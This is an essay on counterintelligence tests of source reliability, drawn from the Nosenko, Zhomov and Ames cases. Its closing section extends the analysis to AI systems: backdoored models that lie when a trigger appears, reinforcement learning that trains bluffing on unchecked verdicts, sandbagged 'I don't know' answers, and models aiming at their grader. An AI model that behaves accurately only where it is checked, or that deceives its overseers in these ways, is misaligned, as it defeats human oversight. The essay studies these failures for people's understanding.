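CIA officers had long judged a report by whether independent sources confirmed it. The CIA study concludes that the theory "shattered the whole basis for confirmation", because no source could be assumed independent if Moscow might be directing them all, and confirmation even became a reason for distrust.

For example, Nosenko urged the CIA to recruit two old friends: Vladimir Suslov, who held a senior post at the United Nations in New York, and Vasiliy Vakhrushev, a counselor at the Soviet delegation to UNESCO in Paris. Both drank too much, had had marital problems and plainly enjoyed living abroad. The agency had independent evidence that they might be open to an approach, and in July 1964 its Soviet division took that evidence as support for its suspicion that the KGB was offering them.

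The CIA's inspector general reported in 1968 that the division had acquired a reputation for excessive pessimism and that it depicted Soviet intelligence as almost never missing an opportunity. Senior officers told Hart that the theory had set the agency's Soviet work back by years. Nearly all of the agency's best human sources on the Soviet bloc had been volunteers, and the theory made volunteers the hardest sources to accept. The search for the spy also permanently damaged the careers of several innocent officers, according to Heuer.

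Hart's evidence for the wider harm is weaker than his language suggests. His team did not have time to survey the CIA's case files and relied on a few examples and on interviews. It found that officers had made periodic efforts to pursue Suslov and Vakhrushev, but it could not tell how serious these efforts were. The team also admits that nobody knows how many agents and defectors the agency might otherwise have gained. Heuer adds that Hart attacked the handling of the case so thoroughly that he never really answered the arguments for Nosenko's guilt.

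Clearing Nosenko may have done harm too. The introductory note to Heuer's study, in the version Clark reproduces, praises the study highly but says that Heuer's exoneration of Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect even Ames.

### What the cost test needs

Handing over even a very valuable secret does not prove good faith. Begoum warns that the volunteer may still be a provocation sent by the other side, but suggests that the volunteer's manner sometimes shows whether he is genuine.

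Nosenko's manner did not help the CIA much in judging his good faith. David Murphy, who headed the Soviet division, met him in February 1964 and found him fawning, mechanical and obviously playing a role. Murphy already believed that the KGB had sent him. The security men who lived with Nosenko in the safe house that month described him as a polite, easygoing man who joked with them and wanted to become an American as soon as possible.

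It is more useful to ask when a rational controller would pay the price. Suppose a secret is worth *V* to him, and he thinks there is a chance *q* that the other side already has it or will soon get it anyway. Giving it away then costs him *V*(1 − *q*) on average. Suppose also that a successful deception would be worth *G*, and that the secret raises the chance of success by *p*. He should release the secret if

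*V(1 − q) < pG*

Suppose a controller has a secret worth 100 that nobody else is close to finding. Releasing it would raise the chance that a deception worth 1,000 succeeds by five percentage points. He would lose 100 for an expected gain of 50, so he keeps the secret. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that the other side will get it anyway, his expected loss falls to 40 and he releases it. If the deception is worth 10,000, the expected gain rises to 500, and he releases the secret even when nobody else is close to finding it. The receiving service would see the same secret in all three cases, but it is good evidence of a source's loyalty only in the first, because a controller would have withheld it.

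A service therefore has to know how much the secret matters to this particular controller. McCoy's exercise of imagining the Soviet agents as American ones shows how much it would matter to Americans. Begoum instead advises case officers to put themselves in the adversary's place without assuming he shares their own service's motives. The KGB might have cared less than the CIA about an aging agent and more about the names of its officers. The officers' fear of punishment also matters, because approving a release can be risky for an officer even when his country would lose little.

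The service also has to know what the controller thought he had already lost. Golitsyn said the KGB's disinformation department kept files, arranged by subject, of everything it knew opposing services had. It learned this from double agents, captured agents and people who had defected to the Soviets. Its estimates would still have been rough, since it could not know what a KGB officer who defected to the West had picked up from office gossip. If the controller was still meeting and paying a spy, or still recording from a microphone, shortly before his supposed agent gave that secret away, he probably did not think it was already lost.

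A deceiver's potential gain is the hardest thing to judge. Heuer observes that there can always be a goal important enough to justify any sacrifice, and that deception is most likely when the stakes are highest. Judging good faith by the size of the sacrifice is therefore most reliable in routine cases and may fail in the rare cases where the stakes are high.

In January 1964 the Soviet leaders badly needed the Americans to believe that they had not killed Kennedy. A convincing witness to what was in Oswald's KGB file might have been worth losing many agents and microphones. Nosenko's account of the file could even have been true, and the only deception could have been about who sent him. But he had first approached the CIA in 1962, seventeen months before the assassination, so Oswald might explain why the KGB would use him in 1964 but not why it would have sent him in the first place.

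An intelligence service can at least require anyone who suspects a source to say what the deception is for. Golitsyn and other critics had suggested at various times that Nosenko had come to discredit Golitsyn, to help the KGB kidnap him, to waste investigators' time or to protect a spy. In 1967 Rufus Taylor, the CIA's deputy director, reviewed the papers and interviewed both Angleton and Murphy. He later recalled that he could not get anyone to tell him what Nosenko's mission was supposed to be, even on their own theory. Without specifying a definite aim, the critics could set no limit on what the KGB might have given up to achieve it, so no secret Nosenko revealed could have cleared him.

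## When the controller stages the confirmation

A check is good evidence only if the controller cannot decide how it comes out. Most of the checks described so far met that condition because they compared a report with something the controller could not change, such as the price of bread or the position of an airfield. But a source inside a hostile service often predicts what that service is about to do. If the service has sent him, it can make his prediction come true by doing what he predicted. MI5 staged a small confirmation when it put an obituary in a Liverpool newspaper for an agent who had never existed. The KGB staged a much larger one in 1987 to protect Aldrich Ames, its spy inside the CIA.

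### The man on the night train

In June 1985 Ames sold the KGB the identities of more than a dozen Soviet citizens secretly working for the United States. Over the next two years the CIA learned in bursts that it was losing its agents, but it didn't know why. Losses like these suggest a traitor, so the KGB, according to Orleans, promoted two other explanations. One was that it had found a technical way into the CIA's station at the Moscow embassy. An anonymous writer who said he was a KGB officer made this claim in letters to a CIA officer in Bonn in 1986. The CIA called him Mister X and later concluded that he was fictional. The other explanation was that the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, the branch in which Nosenko had served, had followed and outwitted careless American officers on the streets of Moscow.

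Aleksandr Zhomov was to deliver the story about surveillance. He was 32, had worked for the KGB for ten years and supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. One night in May 1987 he approached Jack Downing, the head of the CIA's Moscow station, in the last car of the overnight train to Leningrad. Zhomov gave him a very long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In the note he described his job without giving his name, complained about the Soviet system and a failing marriage, and offered to spy for the CIA, saying he wanted to leave for America. The CIA gave him the code name GTPROLOGUE.

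The note also set out how the two men would communicate. Every Friday evening Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or movie theaters and leave his car unlocked with his briefcase inside. Zhomov, whose job gave him a pretext for searching it, would leave documents there on Fridays of his choosing, about once a month. Downing could leave questions in a marked envelope. The CIA therefore never had a chance to question Zhomov at length. He could refuse a longer meeting by saying he knew better than most how closely the KGB watched everyone. A frightened volunteer might have wanted the same arrangement, so it was weak evidence against him.

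### A prediction that came true

In June 1987 Zhomov told the CIA that the KGB was about to send a series of false volunteers to the CIA's Moscow station. They would look attractive to the Americans and keep the station too busy to deal with real volunteers. Men matching his descriptions came forward in July and over the next four months. The CIA took this as proof that he had access to the Directorate's plans.

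He did have access, but only because the KGB had given him a part in those plans. A correct prediction can look like strong support for a source even when it is weak evidence of his good faith, as the calculation below shows. Suppose the CIA initially thought there was a 40% chance that Zhomov was genuine, a 40% chance that the KGB had sent him, and a 20% chance that he was a fabricator with no access. If he was genuine, his prediction would have an 80% chance of coming true, since the KGB might still change its plans, while a fabricator would have to guess.

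| Who the source is | Belief before | Chance that the prediction comes true | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Controlled by the KGB | 40% | 100% | 55% |
| Fabricator | 20% | 2% | 1% |

The probability that he was genuine rises slightly, but only because the prediction nearly rules out that he was a fabricator. The probability that the KGB controlled him rises much more. An officer worried mainly about fabricators would be reassured by evidence that should have made him suspect a dangle.

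Garbo's warning of the Normandy landings was also a prediction of what his own side would do, but the Allies would have landed whether or not he predicted it. The KGB sent its false volunteers largely to prove Zhomov right. A better test would have been a prediction about something the KGB could not arrange, or could arrange only by seriously harming its own interests, but a surveillance officer in Moscow could not be expected to know much of that kind.

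Orleans calls the KGB's campaign costly, but the KGB also gained from it. The CIA's leaders feared that if the station turned all the false volunteers away, the KGB would suspect Zhomov of having exposed them, so they told the station to deal with these men as if it believed them. This soon took up most of the station officers' time, although everyone involved knew that the men would provide no reliable intelligence. An officer applying the cost test to Zhomov would have had to subtract this gain from the campaign's cost to the KGB.

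Zhomov also handed over a complete and accurate list of the CIA sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with the fate of each. He explained every loss with the surveillance story, which was false. The CIA could compare the names with its own losses, so the list gave away little that it would not have found out anyway. The CIA had no similar way to check the causes of the losses, which were what it most wanted to know.

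The explanation was also easy to believe at the time. CIA officers in Moscow had begun to fear that the KGB could follow them without being seen. Investigators were looking for a technical penetration, partly because of earlier KGB disinformation, and were finding nothing. As that false KGB story lost support, this one became more plausible.

The order of events is uncertain. Orleans writes that the predicted volunteers had established Zhomov's good faith before he passed the list, but also dates the list to June, a month before the first volunteer appeared. If June is right, the volunteers could have made the explanation more convincing only after the CIA had received it. Orleans worked entirely from public accounts, which sometimes contradict each other. Sandra Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, former CIA officers who wrote a book about the Ames case, put the start of the affair a year later,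 in June 1988.

### Why a staff officer seemed safe

Many CIA officers trusted Zhomov partly because he was a regular KGB staff officer. Burton Gerber had reviewed the volunteers Angleton rejected and found no case in which the KGB had dangled a staff officer. Over the years, the CIA's Soviet division turned this finding into a rule of thumb that the KGB never dangled staff officers. FBI agents had reached the same view on their own. Orleans found no sign that Gerber ever offered his finding as a guarantee.

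The generalization rested on few cases. Most of the volunteers Gerber studied were probably genuine, so only a minority of his cases were evidence about real dangles. If there were ten dangles, and none was a staff officer, the KGB could still have been using staff officers in as many as a quarter of its dangles.

The rule was also useful only as long as the KGB didn't know about it. Suppose that 20% of genuine KGB volunteers are staff officers but only 1% of dangles are. Learning that a man is a staff officer then multiplies the odds that he is genuine by 20, which raises an even chance to 95%. If the KGB finds out and starts using staff officers for 10% of its dangles, the same fact only doubles the odds, which raises an even chance to 67%, but an officer relying on the old figure would still put it at 95%.

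The KGB probably did find out. Ames first sold it the names of several sources whom the CIA had already recognized as dangles and was running to see what the KGB wanted. He told himself that this was harmless because the KGB wouldn't punish its own agents. But the names showed the KGB which of its dangles had failed, and Ames later coached it on making better ones. Orleans thinks Ames probably passed on the rule about staff officers as well.

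CIA officers might have noticed the problem, even without knowing about Ames, if they had asked why the KGB had avoided using staff officers. The KGB was afraid they would defect. But Zhomov lived and worked in Moscow, where the KGB could watch him constantly, and he had arranged never to spend more than a moment with an American. Using him therefore still carried some risk of defection, but far less than sending a staff officer to meet the CIA in Vienna or Geneva.

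Other parts of his approach would have looked suspicious to the KGB itself. Its foreign intelligence branch saw an immediate, explicit offer to spy, together with a ready-made plan for future contact, as typical signs of a dangle.

### Redmond's four means

Intelligence officers call a place like Soviet Moscow a denied area, because the local service watches foreigners so closely that officers can hardly meet their agents. A CIA officer there could spend perhaps four to seven minutes with a source, too little time for a polygraph test or a thorough debriefing. Paul Redmond, who was Gerber's deputy when the Soviet division took Zhomov on, later said that a service could still test a source by recruiting someone inside the opposing service, judging the value of the source's intelligence, seeing whether other sources corroborated it, and examining the circumstances of the case, particularly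 how it began.

A well-placed agent inside the KGB might have settled the question immediately, but Ames, the KGB's own agent inside the CIA, had just betrayed the CIA's best ones. The CIA had to wait until November 1989, when Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the Second Chief Directorate, defected to the FBI in New Jersey. He recognized Zhomov in a photograph and gave the CIA his name. Papushin showed no sign of knowing that Zhomov was a double agent, but he said Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter, which contradicted what Zhomov had told the Americans.

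Zhomov's first two deliveries, a warning about false agents and an account of what had happened to the others, seemed valuable to a service that had lost most of its agents. But neither did the KGB much harm, and nothing he supplied afterward was certain to hurt it. Officers could judge him favorably on those two deliveries, but if they looked for continuing damage to the KGB, they had more reason to doubt him every month.

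The KGB controlled both Zhomov and the false volunteers, and it had every reason to make their evidence agree. They seemed to the CIA to be independent sources because Zhomov's messages came through a briefcase in Downing's car, while the volunteers approached the station in their own ways.

That left the origin of the case, which was mixed evidence. Zhomov's rank was in his favor because of the rule about staff officers, but his timing was suspicious. He had appeared just when the CIA most wanted an explanation for its losses, in a job where he could plausibly provide one. Some officers found this unsettling from the start, though genuine volunteers sometimes arrive at convenient moments too.

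The KGB defeated or blunted all four tests because it had prepared for them. The tests are still useful, because few controllers have a spy in the office that evaluates their agent. A controller who had to guess what the CIA was looking for would have found the same tests much harder to defeat.

### The passport to Helsinki

The CIA always allowed that Zhomov might be a dangle, but Gerber and Redmond decided to run him because they thought they would gain something either way. If he was genuine, he would be an excellent source, and if they later found out that he was a dangle, his reports would show what the KGB wanted them to believe. Their reasoning was sound as long as they could eventually tell which he was. Without knowing that, they couldn't tell whether his account of the losses was valuable or a sign that the true explanation lay elsewhere.

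The counterintelligence officers investigating the losses wanted to ask him questions that would test his loyalty. Some of the division's leaders resisted, fearing that pressing him too hard would "make him mad". When the CIA did ask him such questions, the officers found his answers vague or improbable. Like earlier KGB dangles, he claimed only occasional access to information that a man in his job should have been able to get easily. He also said he was saving his most sensitive information until he was safely out of the country, but he never asked when that would be.

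Another clue was that the KGB handled two of the false volunteers so clumsily that it plainly exposed them as provocations, and it made no apparent effort to repair the damage. Presumably it didn't need to, since it had already arranged for Zhomov to expose them. The Moscow station attributed the blunder to the Directorate's usual poor work, but that was hard to reconcile with Zhomov's claim that the same Directorate's brilliance had caused the CIA's losses.

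None of this was conclusive, because a genuine source may be evasive out of fear, and a man can hide an unhappy marriage from his colleagues. By April 1990, five people at CIA headquarters knew the details of the case, and they voted informally after each exchange with Zhomov. In only about half of those votes did a majority think he was genuine.

The CIA then tested Zhomov by offering to get him out of the Soviet Union. He accepted and supplied photographs, and the CIA left him an altered American passport at a hiding place in Moscow. On July 10, 1990, he was supposed to travel to Estonia and then take a ferry to Helsinki. To pass the test, the KGB would have to let him go, giving the Americans a staff officer who knew its work in detail.

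By July 14 he had not arrived. That night, on the train to Leningrad, a man who may have been Zhomov slipped a note to the wife of Mike Cline, Downing's successor. In it, the writer angrily complained that the passport identity was too risky to use and said he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance and saw Zhomov openly working with the team following them. The division's leaders concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

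The missed ferry alone would have been weaker evidence. Suppose the CIA thought there was a 50% chance that he was genuine, and that a genuine volunteer would have made the journey 70% of the time and a controlled one 5% of the time. His failure to appear would then lower the chance that he was genuine to 24%. A real defector might lose his nerve or distrust the passport, but one who had just written in terror of discovery would be unlikely to appear openly in front of the Americans a few hours later.

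### What the KGB gained

By then Zhomov had helped to discredit at least one honest source. Sergey Fedorenko, a Soviet academic who had been able to leave the country, had volunteered information to the CIA. In 1989 the agency discarded his reporting as possibly under KGB control, apparently in part because of what Zhomov had told it about dangles. Zhomov's warnings could discredit him because they described volunteers chosen for their appeal to the Americans, and a genuine volunteer with good information would fit that description too.

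The dangles also reduced the share of volunteers who were genuine. If two genuine volunteers and one dangle would normally approach a station in a year, a newcomer has a 67% chance of being genuine. If the KGB sends six more dangles, the chance falls to 22%. The station can offset some of that drop by recognizing the additional dangles, but here it relied on a man who was himself a dangle to identify them. The CIA had made a similar mistake when it used Golitsyn's statements to judge Nosenko.

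Ames was one of the few people in the CIA who doubted that Zhomov's reports applied to Fedorenko. He apparently did not know that Zhomov worked for the KGB, since in 1990 he warned his Soviet handlers about this new American source. They assured him that Zhomov would not betray him. Orleans suggests that the KGB may also have used the warning to test Ames. The KGB already knew the truth about Zhomov, so it could see whether Ames reported the case and whether he got the details right. If the KGB did use the warning this way, it had the kind of check it had denied the CIA, because Ames couldn't have known which answers his handlers already had.

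It is less clear how much Zhomov delayed the search for Ames. Grey Dynamics says that his false records put off the discovery, but Orleans finds no evidence that the CIA ever seriously preferred the surveillance story to the possibility of a spy. At most, the CIA considered the story worth investigating. It began to focus on Ames only in November 1989, as one of several suspects, and more exclusively in the spring of 1991. The KGB may have wanted only to divert attention for a while. It probably succeeded to some extent, but the investigation was slow for other reasons too, and nobody can say how much of the delay Zhomov caused.

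### The reports without warnings

Other controlled agents told the CIA about Soviet weapons and policy, and the CIA sent some of their information to the Pentagon and the White House. *Deutch's Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment (1995)* disclosed this on October 31 of that year. John Deutch, then the CIA director, said that Ames had enabled Moscow to pass selected feed material through agents it controlled by identifying the CIA's agents. The CIA had known or suspected that Moscow controlled some of the agency's sources, but had not told the people who read their reports.

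Deutch gave no figures in his October statement but provided them in a longer one in December, which James Risen of the Los Angeles Times describes in *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*. Of the 95 reports, 35 came from known double agents and 60 from suspected ones, and three of the 95 went to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had said in November that 11 of the 35 had gone to presidents.

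These figures cover only reports that lacked a proper warning. The CIA's rules allowed officers to circulate what a double agent said as long as they made clear that the source was questionable. The total number of reports from controlled agents must therefore have been higher than 95.

Investigators disagreed about who should have known. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997) dates the CIA's suspicions about its sources to as early as 1986, when the Soviets were arresting and executing the agents Ames had named. According to the committee's summary of an inquiry by the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, the agency appeared to have done little to find out whether its remaining sources were telling the truth. Time's *The CIA* puts the discovery of the ruse in 1991. Both dates could be right if CIA officers suspected their sources for several years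 before they were sure, but in either case the officers should have warned their readers.

Hitz wanted to hold the former directors William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey responsible. They protested in a joint letter that nobody had told them suspect material was going to the White House, and that Hitz himself had failed to mention the practice in an earlier report (Cornwell, 1995, *Bogus reports to White House heap new shame on CIA*). Deutch did not punish the directors. He reprimanded the one responsible officer who still worked for the agency, reprimanded or warned four who had left, and barred two others from ever returning.

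In *The CIA*, a newspaper commentary from the same month, Thomas Powers suspected that the directors had deliberately kept the reports flowing so that the president would not ask why they had stopped and learn that the CIA had lost its best agents. Powers thought any experienced officer would know that the other side was in control once a service's spies had vanished. The directors replied that they could not have known this until they understood what had gone wrong in 1985 and 1986.

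The directors had a reasonable point about the early years. The arrests showed that the KGB had found some agents, but an agent who was still free might be one it had missed. Until Ames was arrested in 1994, investigators did not have his confession to help them separate the agents he had betrayed from the others. Powers himself conceded that there was no proof of his theory that would stand up in court. But uncertainty about a source was a reason to warn readers, so the directors' argument barely excuses the 60 reports from suspected agents and does not excuse the 35 from known ones.

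### Whether the material was useful anyway

According to Time, one CIA officer sent senior officials 16 reports without mentioning that they came from double agents. He said in his defense that the material was valuable and accurate. This defense has some merit, because a genuine document about a missile is informative whoever hands it over, and the CIA would have been foolish to throw all such material away.

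Time objected that the agency could never be certain it had separated fact from fiction. To call the material accurate, the officer must have compared it with other evidence, so the reports he could check probably added little to what readers could learn without them. A true report would have been especially useful where he had no other evidence, but then he had no good way of knowing it was true.

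Even a perfect separation would not have removed the problem, because the KGB also decided which facts to pass on. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten projects to build new aircraft and missiles, of which three were going well and seven had stalled. Its controlled agents could supply genuine documents about the three and never mention the seven, and every report would pass every check. Readers who took the reports for a fair sample would conclude that Soviet weapons development was thriving. They could at least ask what was missing if they knew that the KGB had chosen the reports.

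In his December statement, Deutch said that the United States had found it harder to see how far Russian military technology had declined in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The KGB's selection of material may have contributed to this, but so did the loss of the agents who could have reported the failures. The two effects are hard to separate because Ames caused both.

Without warnings, readers could also mistake reports from one source for independent reports from several. According to Time, Moscow had at least half a dozen double agents reporting to the CIA. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim about a new radar has a 50% chance of being true, and that each independent source supporting it multiplies the odds by four. One source would raise the probability to 80%, and two would raise it to 94%. If one KGB office wrote both reports, the second adds nothing and the probability should stay at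 80%, or be lower if the analyst suspects deception. The analyst can't make this correction unless someone reveals that the same office may control both agents.

Specter thought the reports might have cost the Pentagon billions of dollars in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials answered that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon solely because of what a Russian spy had said. In preliminary studies, the State and Defense Departments found that the reports had played no significant role in decisions about policy, military doctrine or budgets. Donald Yockey, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer in the late 1980s, said that military intelligence had influenced him more than the CIA had, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spies' Lies*. Deutch described the effect on weapons programs as ranging from negligible to "measurable, but only on the margin", but Government Executive's *Rethinking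 Intelligence* (1996) recounts that he also told Congress the tainted reporting had substantially shaped the debate.

Deutch's two statements are compatible, because a report can influence what officials argue about without determining what they buy. But the departments were reviewing their own decisions and had little reason to look hard for mistakes. They were also unlikely to find a weapon the Pentagon had bought because of one report, since officials rarely decide that way. A slightly exaggerated estimate of Soviet strength could have influenced many decisions without deciding any of them. There is no good evidence for a loss of billions, but the reports probably had some marginal effect.

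Even Moscow's aim is uncertain. Cornwell thought it might have been trying to draw the United States into wasteful spending. Powers objected that frightening the Americans into building more weapons would have hurt the Soviet Union, which was already struggling to keep up. He suggested, without direct evidence, that the KGB might instead have been working against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was trying to slow the arms race. If the CIA had told its readers which sources were doubtful, analysts could have begun comparing such theories with the reports while the deception was still going on.

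In the fall of 1995 Deutch announced a new review process for sensitive reports from human sources, independent of the officers who ran the sources. He also brought analysts and counterintelligence officers into cases from the start, and promised to reward officers for the quality of their recruits instead of the number. But a warning about a source is useful only if it reaches the person making the decision. In 1993, after the CIA had begun to attach warnings, it sent the Pentagon a report on Russian antiaircraft capabilities that clearly stated the agency's doubts about the source. Air Force officials thought the report would help them defend their $73 billion F-22 fighter program. According to Time, they removed the warning from the summary they sent to Deutch, who was then under secretary of defense and their superior.

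## What could make an AI accurate only where it is checked

In the cases so far, somebody chose which of the source's reports would be true. An AI system may be accurate mainly where people check it even if nobody made such a choice.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses an AI system to read 10,000 intercepted messages a day. Each evening the system lists the 30 items it rates most important and adds that the remaining messages contain nothing about an attack. Analysts read the list but not the messages. Over a year, later events or other sources confirm or refute about a fifth of the listed items, and the system proves right on 97% of those. The agency uses this figure to decide how far to trust the system, and the developer trains the next version on the same scores. Nobody scores the nightly claim about the remaining messages, because checking it would mean reading them.

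One night the system gives a false all-clear. The analysts would read the same sentence whether this was an error, a bluff or disloyalty. It would be an error if the system misunderstood the warning, a bluff if it gave the all-clear without good grounds because training had rewarded it for doing so, and disloyalty if it left the warning out to serve an aim opposed to the agency's.

The agency should consider error first, because error needs no special explanation. Later events usually show whether a report on a plain matter, such as the date a ship sails, was right, but they seldom show whether a minister meant what he said. A system that is right on 97% of easy items and 75% of hard ones would therefore be more accurate where people can check it, even without bad faith.

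If the AI is bluffing or disloyal, the premises of the chickenfeed argument apply again: the controller knows what the other side can check, loses little by passing on true items, and saves the lie for something important. The second premise holds almost automatically for this system, because the agency already has the messages and an accurate summary reveals no secret that an adversary could have withheld. A test of how much the source gives up by reporting truthfully would therefore measure very little.

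For an AI to be accurate only where it is checked, something has to make it behave differently on checked and unchecked items. Tampering by an outsider, ordinary training or the system's own aims could each do this. For the system to lie about the most important item, something also has to make it single out that item, and training that only rewards passing a check gives it no reason to do so.

### Tampering by an outsider

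A hostile intelligence service or a bribed contractor could alter the model, or the data used to train it, so that it works normally until it meets a particular cue. Engineers call the hidden behavior a backdoor and the cue a trigger. Of the possible causes, this is the most similar to a human source being run by a controller.

Researchers have deliberately trained language models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a message contains an irrelevant cue, such as an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 combinations of model and cue, using models that other researchers had trained. Six combinations met a standard that included at least 90% accuracy without the cue and at most 60% with it. A tester who never used the cue would have missed the problem in those six. The other six fell short of the standard, which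 suggests that this kind of training does not always work as planned.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal tampering, because *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that tampered examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

Someone who plants a backdoor needs only a cue that is unlikely to appear in the agency's tests, not knowledge of everything the agency can check. MI5's task was much harder, but it could adjust each message after seeing how the Germans had received the last one. An outsider who plants a backdoor has to decide in advance what will trigger it and what the model will then do. He may lose his chance if the agency replaces the model or the crisis takes a form he did not expect.

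An adversary whose messages the system reads would be better placed, because he could put the cue in one of them whenever he chose. The chickenfeed argument would then apply almost unchanged, and a good record before that day would be almost no evidence of whether someone had tampered with the model. The model would not need to have any aim or represent whom it serves. It would be an unwitting double agent, which Begoum thought extremely rare among humans.

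### Paying for a verdict nobody can confirm

Ordinary training can produce a similar record without an adversary. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various answers and the better-rewarded ones become more likely. If the rewards depend on a check, the model learns to give whatever answers pass the check.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when rewarding answers without checking them teaches a model to bluff. In one task, the model judges whether a short computer program is correct. If it answers that the program is buggy, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Running the program on that input can confirm the answer. But no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct, because the next test might expose a bug. Training therefore rewards the answer "correct" without checking it, and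 the model bluffs when it gives that answer for a buggy program.

The bluff pays a fixed amount *b*. A valid counterexample pays *r*, and an invalid one pays nothing. If the model finds a valid counterexample with probability *p*, then trying to find one pays *pr* on average. Trying pays better than bluffing when

*pr/b > 1*

Suppose the bluff earns a reward of 1, a valid counterexample earns 1.20, and the model finds one 70% of the time. Trying to find one then earns 0.84 on average, which is less than the bluff. The training method samples eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If four are bluffs and four are attempts, the average is 0.92, so the bluffs earn 0.08 more than the average and the attempts typically earn 0.08 less. Each round of training therefore makes bluffing a little more common. If a valid counterexample earns 1.60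 instead, an attempt earns 1.12 on average, and training favors the attempts.

In the agency's case, the all-clear corresponds to the verdict "correct", and quoting a message that reveals an attack corresponds to the counterexample. A developer who rewards every all-clear that nobody contradicts, and rewards a confirmed warning only slightly more, could train the system to stop looking. The less often the system succeeds in finding warnings that are there, the larger the reward for a confirmed warning must be to keep it looking.

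Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold on two small models that judged programs, on a third that solved grade-school math problems, and most thoroughly on logic puzzles. In the puzzles, a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A program could have checked either answer, but they deliberately rewarded one answer without a proof so that it would stand in for "correct". They define a model's honesty as how often it gives the other answer when that answer is right. The table shows the results for puzzles with proofs two levels deep, where the model began with a success rate of 77%.

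| Starting value of *pr/b* | Share of honest verdicts during training |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Collapsed to 3% or less in every run |
| 0.93 | Recovered in one of two runs |
| 0.95 | Fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs |
| 1.07 and 1.25 | Fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98% |
| 1.6 to 3.0 | Stayed between 97% and 100% |

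No run on any task collapsed if it started above 1. In runs that started well below 1, honest verdicts almost disappeared, and the collapse looked permanent. Once a model stops attempting the task, it no longer produces successes that training could reinforce.

Some runs just below the threshold recovered because *p* rose. Training under a real check made the models better at finding evidence. At a starting ratio of 0.95, the success rate climbed from 77% to about 86%, enough to make trying the better choice. The paper's title refers to this as a race because the model has to become good at finding evidence before it stops looking. Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed the explanation with a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine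 with a real check survived.

The early dip just above the threshold has a different cause. Half of the programs were correct, and on those, training rightly reinforced the verdict "correct". This also made the model more likely to call buggy programs correct, until it learned to tell the two groups apart. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model was calling every correct program buggy too.

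Raising the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a reward ratio of 2, the two models that judged programs still recognized correct ones 79% and 78% of the time after training, about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time, although they caught 93% and 87% of the buggy ones. The large reward for finding bugs had made them call correct programs buggy, even though no counterexample to a correct program could earn a reward.

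A track record would expose one of these two failures far more readily than the other. A model that calls good programs buggy submits counterexamples that fail, which anyone checking them will notice. A model that has learned to bluff submits almost no counterexamples, so the same check can't refute its verdicts. A manager who looked only at failed checks might prefer the bluffing model and cut the reward for finding bugs, which would strengthen the incentive to bluff.

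Bluffing also differed from error here, because measurements inside the collapsed puzzle models showed that they still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle while giving both the same answer. But nothing in the experiment suggests an aim beyond the reward, and the models bluffed on nearly everything rather than saving their bluffs for important cases. Checking even a few dozen such verdicts later would probably expose a model like that, whereas a controller who needs only one lie could easily escape detection by such a check.

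The exact threshold may not carry over to larger systems. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained for at most 200 steps. The results on programs come from a single run per setting and only place the threshold between 0.95 and 2. A common version of the training method also rescales the rewards, which would change the threshold. The tasks were artificial, and the rewards were designed to favor bluffing. The comparison behind the threshold is simple enough that it probably matters elsewhere, but a developer would have to measure *p* for the actual model and task. That would be difficult for the agency's system, because it requires knowing how many warnings the system missed.

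The rewards can also train a model to withhold answers it could give. In the math task, "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward, so a model that collapsed to that answer would give it even on problems it could have solved, and an analyst might mistake this for modesty.

### Harder questions

The questions people can't check are often the hardest, and there is some evidence that models answer hard questions less honestly. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models on puzzles about which people could contact one another, directly or through others, using prompts that gave the models no reason to lie.

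Wu and colleagues calculated two scores. One compares a model's accuracy on equally difficult puzzles with opposite answers, to see whether the model favors one conclusion. The other measures how often a model gets a long puzzle wrong but correctly answers a shorter question about the same facts. They treat the short answer as a sign of what the model believes. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles became harder, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

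They accept that neither score alone establishes deception. A model may lean toward one answer because it is consistently mistaken, and it may contradict itself because it is guessing. They consider high scores on both to be strong evidence of deception. But a model that can follow a short chain of contacts, and assumes a long one is unbroken when it loses track, would also score high on both without trying to mislead anybody. The results therefore fit bluffing at least as well as deception, and they may even fit plain error.

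Asad and colleagues tried to separate error from deception by asking models how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. In two sets of scenarios that put conflicting pressures on three models but did not instruct them to lie, an automated monitor judged 8% to 57% of answers deceptive, depending on the model and the scenarios. The models tended to rate deceptive answers higher for defensibility than for likelihood of being true. A model that is merely mistaken would have no reason to rate the two differently. However, some of the models with backdoors rated their false answers as very likely to be true, so this method can fail to detect deception in the case that most resembles a double agent.

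### Siding with the grader

The models in the bluffing experiments didn't have to represent the process that scored them. A more capable model may learn what its grader rewards and aim for that, whatever the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the users want.

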